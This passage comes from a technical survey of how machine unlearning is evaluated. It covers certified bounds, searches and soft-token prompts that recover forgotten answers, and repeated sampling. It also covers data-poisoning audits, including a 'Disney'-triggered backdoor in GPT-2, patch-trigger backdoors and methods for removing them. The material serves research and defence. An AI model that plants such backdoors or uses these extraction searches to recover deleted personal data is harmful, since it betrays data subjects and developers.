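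Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels raises the dimension, but the change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions. They attribute this difference at least partly to how spread out the images are, and they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

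Step 4 repeats the error of Proposition 1. It also relies on a lemma whose proof wrongly assumes that any two different models label the image in question differently. The CIFAR-10 results show that separately trained models agree on most photographs.

### What the bound amounts to

Even taken at face value, the bound guarantees very little. Let ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, τ = 0.03 and d = 3,072. The calculation is:

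- The leading factor is 0.00002/0.632, or about 0.000032.
- The exponential term is √(π/8) · exp(−2 − 1.38), or about 0.02, so the expression in braces is about 0.98 if the hidden constant is 1.
- The product is about 0.000031, or 3 in 100,000.

A larger τ cannot help, because the expression in braces never exceeds 1. The guaranteed probability of the "inevitable" outcome is about 0.003%, although the valid first two steps alone would give 84% for a random point on the sphere.

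The bound also moves in the wrong direction. With the same δ, the leading factor falls from about 0.00021 when ε is 0.1 towards 0.00002 as ε grows, so a stronger certificate, meaning a smaller ε, appears to guarantee more disagreement. Hsu and colleagues call 2δ the upper limit that the probability approaches for large ε, but it is the leading factor's lower limit.

They add in a footnote that the bound becomes zero under exact unlearning, because the models are then identical. Exact unlearning makes the distributions identical, not the models. The limit is wrong as well. Setting δ = kε for some constant k and letting ε shrink to zero gives

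2kε / (1 − e^−ε) → 2k

With k = 0.01, the leading factor approaches 2%, even as the guarantee approaches exact unlearning.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the sphere is a strong assumption, but expect the result to carry over to a cube, where each colour value lies between 0 and 1. How well it carries over depends on how one measures the change to an image. For a region that fills half the cube, the corresponding inequality in Shafahi and colleagues guarantees only that 53% of the cube lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.03 of the region. That distance is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal of 55. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 typically moves an image by 1.66, and at that distance the guarantee exceeds 99.9%. If 0.03 is instead the most that any one colour value may change, the guarantee stays at 53%, and Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions come close to this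 figure.

### A sounder argument for nearby disagreement

The half-sphere assumption isn't needed to show that disagreement is close by. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a version of the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, which relates the probability of landing in a region to the probability of landing near it. Suppose that two models disagree on 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph. The inequality then implies that at least half of all noisy copies are within 2.33 standard deviations of a point where the models disagree. This distance is very short compared with the 55 standard deviations that the noise typically moves the photograph.

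This argument applies to any two models that disagree on a small share of noisy copies, including two retrained ones. It is a good reason to expect disagreement near forgotten images, but it is not evidence that the unlearned model remembers them.

The evidence for residual knowledge therefore comes from the experiments, which do not show that certified models have it. Hsu and colleagues list NTK and noisy gradient descent (NGD) among the methods that already offer certified guarantees, but the theory behind NGD gives no usable ε for a network like ResNet-18. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends that theory to non-convex problems such as training neural networks, where the loss may have many separate low points, but describes its bound for these problems as "not tight enough to be applied in practice".

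They tested their method on logistic regression instead, a much simpler model with a single best solution. Removing one training example took one step of noisy training, compared with 10,000 for retraining, and reached similar accuracy. Removing 100 examples with ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps. Those certificates also cover altered copies of the deleted examples, because the guarantees still hold after post-processing.

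### The claimed trade-off between certification and robustness

Hsu and colleagues also suggest that making a model more robust near forgotten images weakens its certificate. They base this on the method of Chien and colleagues, which trains the original model with noisy gradient descent and then continues the same noisy training on the retain set. Each training process settles into a stable distribution of models that depends on its data. If ε₀ limits the initial gap between the original and retrained distributions, then after K further steps

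ε ≤ ε₀ · exp[−(R₁ + … + R_K)/α]

The gap here is a Rényi divergence of order α, which converts into an (ε, δ) guarantee. Each R is positive, so every step tightens the bound.

The bound tightens more slowly for neural networks when the loss is less smooth, meaning that its gradient can change more abruptly as the parameters move, because each R is then smaller. Larger gradients raise the starting value, ε₀. Where training has a single best solution, doubling the largest possible gradient quadruples the bound on ε₀. Hsu and colleagues argue that a larger τ in RURK makes the loss less smooth and steeper, and so increases ε.

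Their explanation is that the loss on altered copies is generally higher in a larger neighbourhood. But the full version of RURK searches for the copy with the lowest loss, and a larger neighbourhood cannot raise that minimum. The search could still make the loss less smooth, because a small change in the parameters may shift the minimum to a very different copy. RURK's main experiments use random noise instead of a search, so they cannot have this problem.

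The theorem covers only noisy training on the retain set, but RURK also pushes the model away from the forget set. Noisy training with RURK's loss would generally converge to a different distribution from retraining, and more steps would not remove the difference. RURK as tested also adds no noise to its updates, so it has no certificate.

A looser upper bound on ε doesn't show that the models have become easier to tell apart, though a trade-off may still exist. A better test would vary τ in a model simple enough for a useful certificate and compare the results with retraining.

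### Certificates and further training

The guarantee also holds after further training, which counts as post-processing. If someone trains a certified model and a retrained model in the same way on the same data, the results remain (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, even if that data includes the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, reports that image classifiers' accuracy on the forget set could return from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on the retain set alone. With small ε and δ, a certified model would reach that accuracy only about as often as a retrained model given the same further training.

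Such a certificate is hard to obtain for a large network without giving up speed or accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that some certificates for noisy fine-tuning must hold for any two starting models, including random ones. If a certain number of steps guarantees good accuracy from every starting model, it also does so from a random one, and training a random model on the retain set is retraining. The method therefore cannot guarantee good accuracy and also be faster than retraining. The paper proposes assuming only that the original and retrained models are within a certain distance of each other with high probability. This gives a tighter guarantee, but it depends on a correct estimate of that distance.

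When a developer keeps updating a model, each new task or deletion request changes the retrained model that serves as the reference. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the (ε, δ) definition to require the guarantee at every point in the sequence of updates. It finds that keeping performance on earlier tasks can conflict with efficient certified unlearning in this setting, whereas the two goals usually align when the dataset is fixed.

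## Testing with optimised images and reworded questions

Someone with access to a model's parameters can search for the small change to a photograph that best brings the forgotten label back, whereas random noise usually makes the photograph harder to recognise.

A search is far more powerful than random noise of the same size. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" depends equally strongly on each of an image's 3,072 colour values, rising with some and falling with others. Random changes mostly cancel out, so together they typically have only about 55 times the effect of a single change (the square root of 3,072). A search calculates which way to change each value, so all 3,072 effects add up. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why tiny calculated changes can fool them. Random copies let a tester estimate how often a model recognises an image's neighbours, while a search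 can show only that it recognises at least one.

### The Unlearning Mapping Attack

Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, short for Robust Unlearning Benchmark, built their tests around a search that they call the Unlearning Mapping Attack. For each forgotten image x, it looks for the change δ that minimises

D[m(x + δ), o(x)]

where m is the unlearned model, o is the original model before unlearning, and D measures how far apart their outputs are. The search starts from random noise, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers D, and repeats. For classifiers, no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its full range, or 16/255 in a stronger version. The tester needs the forgotten image and full access to both models.

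The benchmark covers classification, image reconstruction and text-to-image generation. Xuan and Li tested 12 different approximate methods. They report 15 because they include retraining and count SalUn three times, once for each task. Only the classification tests include a retrained model.

The classification experiments used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-tuning is the same method as gradient descent (GD), and its "sparse" version also pushes parameters towards zero. Random labelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images. Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would differ if the model had been trained without the forget set. SalUn mainly changes the parameters that matter most to the forget set.

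The table gives the percentage of the CIFAR-100 forget set that each model labelled correctly, before and after a search with the 8/255 limit.

| Model | Ten whole classes, before | After search | Individual images, before | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 99.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 1.3 | 99.8 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| Random labelling | 3.2 | 51.5 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
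| Influence unlearning | 53.4 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 4.1 | 61.6 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

When the forget set was whole classes, the search never made the retrained model output a forgotten label, but it almost always succeeded with three of the five approximate methods. Success rates for the other two, random labelling and SalUn, were close to the retrained model's on CIFAR-10, at 6% and 7%, but reached nearly 100% on Tiny-ImageNet.

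These models have kept something that the retrained model lacks, but it may be only the ability to use the forgotten class's label, rather than a memory of the photographs. The retrained model was almost certain to score zero, because it never uses the label of a class missing from its training data. A tester could check whether the label alone explains the result by running the same search on photographs from other classes. If the search made the model label dogs "aeroplane" as easily as it restored the label of forgotten aeroplanes, the result would be weak evidence that the model remembered the forgotten images.

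When the forget set consisted of individual images, the search made every model, including the retrained models that had never seen them, label more than 99.9% of them correctly on all three datasets. A strong search can make almost any ordinary classifier give a chosen answer, so its success is evidence of memory only where it exceeds that of the same search on a retrained model. Here the search gave no such evidence, and it hid a difference that ordinary accuracy had revealed. On CIFAR-100, the model unlearned by fine-tuning scored 24 points above the retrained model before the search and 0.04 points above it afterwards.

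Xuan and Li conclude instead that retraining itself "lacks sufficient robustness". They want an unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one, and its output on forgotten images to stay far from the original model's regardless of the search. No model can meet both demands for individual images, because the retrained model fails the second. A more useful test would lower the limit on the search until the retrained model no longer reaches 100%, then check whether the unlearned model needs a smaller change. The residual knowledge ratio makes a similar comparison using random copies.

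### Searches that supply the answer

The image-reconstruction test used a model that fills in the hidden parts of a picture. After unlearning, it should fill in forgotten pictures with grey or noise. With an unlearning method called I2I, the model's output initially differed from the original model's by an average of 7.6 intensity levels per colour value. A search for optimised input images, with changes limited to 8/255, reduced the difference to 0.3 levels. With SalUn, the difference fell from 18.5 levels to 1.6.

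The search uses the original model's output as its target, so it may be adding the missing content to the input. It also brought the outputs for retained pictures closer to the original model's, by about a third for I2I and nearly half for SalUn, although neither method was meant to forget those pictures. Running the search on a retrained model would show how much of the recovery came from the search alone, but Xuan and Li left this comparison out because retraining at this scale is usually impractical.

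The text-to-image tests have the same limitation. Xuan and Li searched for prompts that made seven unlearned image generators produce five forgotten subjects. For churches, the search raised the share of successful prompts from 52% to 96% with the unlearning method FMN, but only from 0% to 8% with AdvUnlearn, which trains against such searches. These results rank the methods by how well they resist a search, which may not reflect how much the models have forgotten.

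An experiment on language models shows how much the search for an input can contribute to the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used "soft tokens", vectors that take the place of words in a model's input but need not correspond to real words. The tester adds a few to the end of a question and adjusts them until the model gives a chosen answer. The questions came from TOFU, a standard set of questions and answers about invented authors.

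Before training on TOFU, Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens to give the right answer. After training it needed 2.95, and after unlearning it needed between 3.06 and 3.40, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant. The measure is coarse, though, because Chen and colleagues doubled the number of soft tokens each time a search failed, so they could have missed a small effect. A single soft token, with no question at all, could also make a model produce 150 random characters. The model cannot have remembered these, so the information came from the tester through the soft token.

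### One fact, several questions

Two questions can ask for the same fact without sharing a word, so text has no obvious equivalent of the pixel distance between images. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, define closeness by how a question relates to the forgotten fact. Their example is the fact that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles.

Their benchmark applies the same kinds of change to other facts. The table shows each example question alongside the benchmark's scores for that kind of question. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. The retrained model is the same pretrained language model, fine-tuned only on the retain set.

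| Kind of question | Example | Retrained | 13 unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten question | Who is the son of Prince Charles? | 40 | 37–97 |
| Rephrased | Which person is Prince Charles's son? | 36 | 28–51 |
| Substituted subject | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | 50 | 65–97 |
| Reversed relation | Who is the father of Prince William? | 50 | 82–97 |
| One-step inference | When is Prince Charles' son's birthday? | 49 | 82–99 |

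The first two rows show results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on TOFU, and the others show results for the smaller Phi model on ZsRE, a collection of real-world facts.

All 13 methods scored lower on the rephrased questions than on the original ones, so rephrasing did not bring forgotten answers back on average, but some individual answers did return. A model unlearned with a method called ULD gave the wrong genre when asked what an invented author was known for, but gave the right one, French literature, when the question was reworded. The unlearned models gave correct answers to the rephrased questions a length-adjusted probability of 53% to 71%, compared with 12% for the retrained model. But their probabilities for the original questions were even higher, so most of these models had never forgotten the facts.

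The same problem complicates the ZsRE results. The unlearned models scored far above the retrained model on all three kinds of question, but Wang and colleagues do not report the unlearned models' scores on the original questions. They also adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models' general performance comparable, which may have left the facts largely intact. The retrained model's scores for substituted subjects and reversed relations are identical on every measure, even though the questions differ, so one of the two baselines is probably a mistake. And because the facts are real, Phi's original training data may have included some of them, in which case the "retrained" model was trained on them too.

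A smaller experiment with a reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, does include the original questions. Seven existing methods scored 57 to 63 on them, 58 to 67 on rephrased ones and 72 to 76 on one-step inferences. The forgetting mostly carried over to new wording but less well to inferences. The experiment has no retrained model for comparison, so some of the gap may not be due to memory.

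Wang and colleagues also propose PerMU, which adds noise to the most sensitive words of a question and trains the model towards the less informed answer that results. On rephrased questions in the TOFU test, PerMU lowered the probability of the correct answer to 32%, compared with 53% for the best existing method. On one-step inferences, it still scored 86, compared with 49 for the retrained model.

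### Asking the same question many times

A language model chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, unless the user tells it always to take the likeliest word. Most tests of unlearning do the latter, so they miss answers that the model gives only occasionally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose to sample k answers and score the most revealing one. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of the answers, each between 0 and 1, then

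leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where E is the expected value. If an answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that reveals a fact in only 2% of its answers will do so at least once in 128 attempts with a probability of about 92%.

Sampling, unlike a search with soft tokens, gives the model no information about the answer, but a model sampled often enough will sometimes be right by chance. The table gives results for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 400 TOFU questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question, and another model judged whether they implied the correct answer.

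| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model truly forget. But the retrained model, which had never seen these authors, answered about 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Some answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess. A model can even produce the right number by chance. In a separate test on news articles, a retrained model correctly gave 669 as the new number of a Polish bus route previously numbered 666.

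NPO is best judged by its lead over the retrained model, which grows from about 4 points for a single answer to 12 for 128. Repeated sampling therefore reveals something that a single answer mostly hides, but much less than one might infer from the raw 0.745. LoUK and BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, stay below the retrained model throughout.

The lack of a retrained model matters more on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that models unlearned with RMU were more likely to choose the right option at least once as the number of attempts, k, grew. But with four options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time. Their test with free-form answers is more convincing, because random guessing would rarely succeed. In that test, they also found more leakage when they sampled more answers at high randomness.

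RULE, their own method, samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. It almost eliminates leakage on TOFU, but at 0.041 it is much further from the retrained model than NPO is. Avoiding the right answer this consistently could even reveal it. If an author must write in one of ten genres and the model names only nine of them in hundreds of attempts, the missing one is probably correct.

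### Facts that follow from other facts

A retrained model may also get a forgotten fact right by deducing it from other facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has forgotten this may still know that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The researchers call a fact "deeply" unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the facts that remain, using a given set of rules.

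To meet this standard, a developer has to remove at least one fact from every chain that leads to the target. A developer can usually do this in several ways. In a test collection of 400 family relationships, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove for more than half of the targets. They tried to remove one target at a time from four language models, using four unlearning methods. The methods either left enough facts to deduce the target or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

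Links between facts may also affect which ones unlearning removes. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that models recall a fact more often when it is more entangled with their other knowledge (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). It also reports that this relationship reverses after a form of gradient ascent.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit the damage. They search a model's knowledge for chains of facts that support the target and discard those that don't imply it. They then give each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident of it, and remove the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining chain. They tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter novels with two recent models of about 30 billion parameters, and report that it makes the models forget more deeply than removing the target alone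 and does less harm than removing every supporting fact.

Whether a developer should do this depends on the purpose. If the aim is to keep a fact secret, breaking the chains makes sense, because an outsider learns the fact whether the model remembers it or deduces it. For a deletion request, though, retraining without Camila's statement about her child would leave the facts about her marriage and Wyatt's father in the data, and the retrained model could deduce the deleted fact from them. Deep unlearning would remove a fact that nobody asked to delete, possibly one about somebody else, and so make the model less like the retrained one.

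A test of deletion should clearly include rephrased questions and questions with substituted names, because answering them requires the forgotten fact itself. It should also include questions that reverse a relation or require an inference, but a correct answer to these is evidence of incomplete deletion only if the retrained model would be less likely to give it.

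## Poisoned data whose effects survive or begin with deletion

A model may correctly answer a question about deleted text because it learned the answer from other data. The effect of poisoned data is much less likely to have another source. Whoever planted the poison knows its intended effect, which clean data alone would not produce. If the effect remains after a developer deletes every poisoned sample, the unlearning was incomplete.

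### Four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues turn this idea into a test with four steps:

1. Poison a small part of a clean training set.
2. Train a model on it and measure the poison's effect.
3. Run an unlearning method with all the poisoned samples as the forget set.
4. Measure the effect again.

A successful unlearning method reduces the poison's effect to its level in the retrained model. Pawelczyk and colleagues used four kinds of poison and measured the effect of each differently.

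Targeted poison is meant to make an image classifier mislabel one particular test image. The attacker slightly alters training images from another class, without changing their labels, so that learning from them also pushes the model towards the wrong label for the target. The attack worked for only about 29% of the targets tried, and unlearning could be tested only on those.

The backdoor poison targeted a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the word "Disney", which appears in 355 of the 25,000 training reviews. The poisoned model learned to give the attacker's answer when a review contained the word. The attack's success is measured by how often the model does this on new reviews.

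Indiscriminate poison lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, so ordinary test accuracy measures its effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the poisoning could alter the images. They concede this may be unrealistic, but they wanted a strong effect for the unlearning methods to remove.

Gaussian poison is random noise added to some of the training images. It barely harms the model, but it leaves a mark that an auditor can look for later. Preparing it takes about half a minute, compared with about a week for the indiscriminate poison, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the model in advance.

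Targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate poisons are designed to influence a model far more than ordinary data does, so a method that fails to remove their effects might still handle an ordinary deletion request well. Gaussian poison only adds random noise to an image, which leaves it much closer to ordinary training data. Failure on Gaussian poison is therefore stronger evidence that a method would also fail on ordinary requests.

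### How random noise reveals incomplete unlearning

For each image that receives Gaussian poison, the auditor keeps a copy of the noise, ξ. After unlearning, the auditor takes the original image, without the noise, and calculates the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to that image. The gradient gives the change in the loss for a slight rise in each colour value. The score for the image is

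I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and ξ, ε is the standard deviation of the noise, and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

If the model wasn't trained on the noise, g is independent of ξ, and the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model was trained on the noisy image, its loss tends to be lower on that image than on the original. The loss then falls in the direction of the noise, so the scores are negative on average.

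In one ResNet-18 trained with 750 noisy images, the average score was −0.35 before unlearning and −0.23 after noisy gradient descent (NGD). It was 0.01 for freshly drawn noise. Over 750 images, chance would typically move the average by about 0.04, so the model still depended on the noise after unlearning.

Each image leaves only a faint trace, though. If g were perfectly aligned with the noise, the score would have a magnitude of about 55. With a shift of 0.35, an auditor who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would correctly identify only about 2.4% of the poisoned images. The test can therefore show that a method left traces of the forget set as a whole, but it rarely reveals much about a single image.

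Standard membership inference does worse because it relies on the loss, which depends largely on how easy an image is, so a model also has a low loss on many images it has never seen. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the loss-based test did no better than chance at low false-alarm rates even before unlearning, when the model had been trained on the images. It therefore could not have detected a failure to forget them.

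The noise has nothing to do with what an image shows, so the model could not have learned it from any other image. This avoids the problem with ordinary photographs, many of which a retrained model recognises anyway. The auditor doesn't need to retrain a model for comparison, because the distribution of scores it would produce is known in advance.

Gradient ascent (GA) and some other methods train against the noisy images themselves, so they could overshoot and make the average score positive. An auditor should therefore look for a shift in either direction.

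### What the unlearning methods removed

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight of the methods described earlier on ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and on GPT-2, an older language model. They used the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained it further on IMDb film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 with 1.5% poison. The last column gives the share of Gaussian-poisoned images that an auditor would identify at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a retrained model, this share is also 1%.

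| Model | Test accuracy, indiscriminate poison | Test accuracy, Gaussian poison | Gaussian poison identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 81.7% | – | 2.8% |
| Retrained | 89.2% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| GD | 87.7% | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| EU-k | 49.9% | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NGD | 10.0% | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| GA | 10.0% | 62.1% | 1.8% |

Continued training on the retain set (GD) recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate poison, raising it from 81.67% to 87.71%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. With 2.5% poison, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%. On Gaussian poison, GD was as accurate as the retrained model but did not measurably remove the poison's influence. It also failed on targeted poison.

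NGD removed the most Gaussian poison, but when used against the indiscriminate poison, it reduced the model's accuracy to chance. GA had some success against Gaussian and targeted poison in ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. EU-k and CF-k worsened the indiscriminate poison's effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely failed on this poison, but in their results it reached 85.5% accuracy, about halfway from the poisoned model to the retrained one.

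Even GD's success may be of little use. The 89.24% for retraining is the result after ten epochs, and the same column gives 87.0% after two and 88.2% after four. If these are models trained from scratch for that many epochs, four epochs of retraining gave a better model than ten epochs of unlearning.

The Gaussian test detected a smaller share of the poisoned reviews on GPT-2. With 1.5% poison and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it identified only 11.9% of them before any unlearning, so small differences between methods mean little. With 2.5% poison, it identified 14.3% before unlearning and 14.4% after GD. NGD lowered the share to 11%, but the model's accuracy dropped to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for the retrained model.

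None of the methods removed the backdoor from GPT-2 either. EU-k left the model with 0% accuracy and a 100% poison success rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the last layers destroyed the model's ability to produce text. If so, we can learn little about the poison from this result.

A method's success against one poison therefore does not reliably predict its success against another. *MUBox* (2025), which evaluates unlearning on wrongly labelled images and on backdoors, also reports that results vary greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes poisoned samples whose effect on image generators persists after a developer unlearns them. The model can still produce what it was supposed to forget, and in a test on Van Gogh's style the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

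### Why further training can leave poison in place

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison shifts a model's parameters further than ordinary data do, so undoing the shift takes more steps than a tenth of the original compute allows. They tested this with logistic regression on image features extracted by a clean ResNet-18. Such a model has a single best solution, so they could measure exactly how far the parameters move when samples are left out. Leaving out 384 poisoned samples moved the parameters much further than leaving out 384 random clean ones.

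The other explanation is that poison shifts the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affect. In linear regression, each example moves the parameters along its input vector. If the clean inputs barely vary in some direction, training on them barely changes the parameters in that direction, so the poison's effect there remains.

Pawelczyk and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 1,000 input values per example, of which only the first 50 varied much. They added 1,000 poisoned samples and compared the direction of each step of training on clean data with the direction of the change needed to undo the poison. The two were almost at right angles, so training on clean data did little to undo the poison.

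Both experiments used linear models, and neither explanation has been shown to hold in a neural network, where the features change during training. The ResNet-18 results partly support each explanation at best. NGD removed more Gaussian poison with more training, as one would expect if distance were the only obstacle. The share identified fell from 2.0% after six epochs to 1.5% after ten. But GD made no progress on the same poison, and the linear experiment on direction used indiscriminate poison, the kind that GD mostly repaired in ResNet-18.

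A simpler explanation fits these results better, namely that training on the retain set corrects a model only where it makes mistakes on that set. Indiscriminate poison causes many such mistakes. A model with a backdoor or a targeted poison already handles clean data well, so training it on more clean data changes it very little.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *Subtract the Corruption* and give the same reason for it. They planted backdoors in CLIP, an image model pretrained on pictures and their captions, by poisoning 2% to 20% of the data used to adapt it. The attack success rate was still at or near 100% after brief training on clean images.

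### When a developer finds only part of the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the unlearning method every poisoned sample in all of their tests, but a developer who checks a large dataset will usually find only some of the poisoned samples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named this problem and showed that it needs a different standard of success.

Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained on the retain set, but that model is still poisoned if the retain set contains undiscovered poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point. Exact unlearning and (ε, δ) guarantees don't help, since they only ensure a model close to the retrained one. The right reference is a model trained without any of the poison, including the part that nobody has found. Researchers can train one because they planted the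 poison themselves, but a developer can't without knowing which data is poisoned.

Goel and colleagues put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same wrong label. They then identified a random share of these images, from 10% to 100%, for each method to unlearn. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement when fewer than 80% had been identified. About 100 unidentified images, or 0.2% of the training data, were therefore enough to teach a new model the backdoor.

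Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set, worked when only 10% of the poison was known. It doesn't train on the retain set, so it cannot relearn the backdoor from the poison left in it. But it lowered accuracy on other images by almost nine points, and it failed completely when the attacker instead swapped labels between cats and dogs.

To find the reason, Goel and colleagues examined the ratio that SSD uses, which is a parameter's importance to the forget set divided by its importance to the retain set. A few parameters had ratios of around 800 with the white patch, but none reached 200 with the swapped labels. The backdoor seems to depend on a few parameters that a method can single out, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread across many.

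SSD has also worked only against simple triggers. It failed against Pawelczyk and colleagues' poisons even when every poisoned sample was known. They attribute this to their attacks being more adversarial.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved on SSD in *Potion*. They made its estimates of importance less sensitive to extreme values, so that it damaged fewer parameters by mistake. They also gave developers a way to choose how strongly to apply the method when they don't know how much of the data is poisoned. Potion starts at a low strength and increases it until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the known poison.

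Across tests in which the developer knew of anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them, Potion restored the correct label for 93.7% of the poisoned images, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. Potion reduced accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, by Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), arranges corrupted data by how regular it is and shows how much this success depends on that regularity. A backdoor is highly regular because every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same label. A model can therefore learn the rule from a few undiscovered images and apply it to every image with the trigger. Random labelling errors share no pattern, so an undiscovered one teaches the model a wrong label for that image but hardly affects others. Retraining therefore works better against random errors than against backdoors.

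Potion, by contrast, is better suited to removing a trigger than hundreds of unrelated errors, because it relies on the corruption being concentrated in a few parameters, which is plausible only for the trigger.

REM tries to handle both. It accepts that training on the full dataset will bring some corruption back, and tries to control where in the network it ends up:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
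2. Use negative preference optimization (NPO) to make the original part of the network forget the known corrupted samples. This also damages its general accuracy.
3. Repair the accuracy by training on all the data, with the known corrupted samples passing through one fixed group of the new neurons and every other sample through a random group.
4. Remove the new neurons.

The fixed group is meant to hold what the network learns from the corrupted samples, including the undiscovered ones. In one test that used a trigger, with half of the poisoned samples known, the network gave the attacker's label to about 10% of corrupted images, down from 99% and level with random guessing.

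The table gives averages for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The averages cover random labelling errors, labels swapped between two classes, and a trigger. For each type, between 10% and 100% of the corruption was known.

| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
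| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

On average, plain gradient ascent does better than retraining, so retraining is no longer the standard here. But retraining works well when the developer has identified all of the corrupted data, and gradient ascent fails completely in some settings.

Mozafari and colleagues assume that the developer has lost access to the training data but knows what the trigger looks like. The developer puts the trigger on a small set of new images and briefly trains the model on them, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the parameters shows roughly where the backdoor lies. The developer then subtracts a multiple of that change from the parameters the model had before this brief training.

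Mozafari and colleagues scored each method by multiplying accuracy by the share of triggered images that did not receive the attacker's label. Over six settings with CLIP, their method averaged 90.3 out of 100, compared with 94.5 for a model trained only on clean data and 54.5 for Potion. Potion removed the backdoor in every setting, but it reduced the model to random guessing when 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. As a control, they subtracted a random change of the same size. The backdoor survived, so the direction of the change matters, and general damage to the model would not have been enough to remove it.

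The result may depend on pretraining. When the data was corrupted with wrong labels, the method recovered 69% of the lost accuracy in CLIP but only 35% in networks trained from scratch.

All these methods assume that the corruption a developer knows about resembles the rest. Goel and colleagues drew the known samples at random from all the poisoned ones, as would happen if a developer carefully checked a random part of the dataset. An attacker who knew about the method could plant several kinds of poison, and a developer who found one kind would then learn little about the others. Goel and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

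### Deletion requests that cause harm

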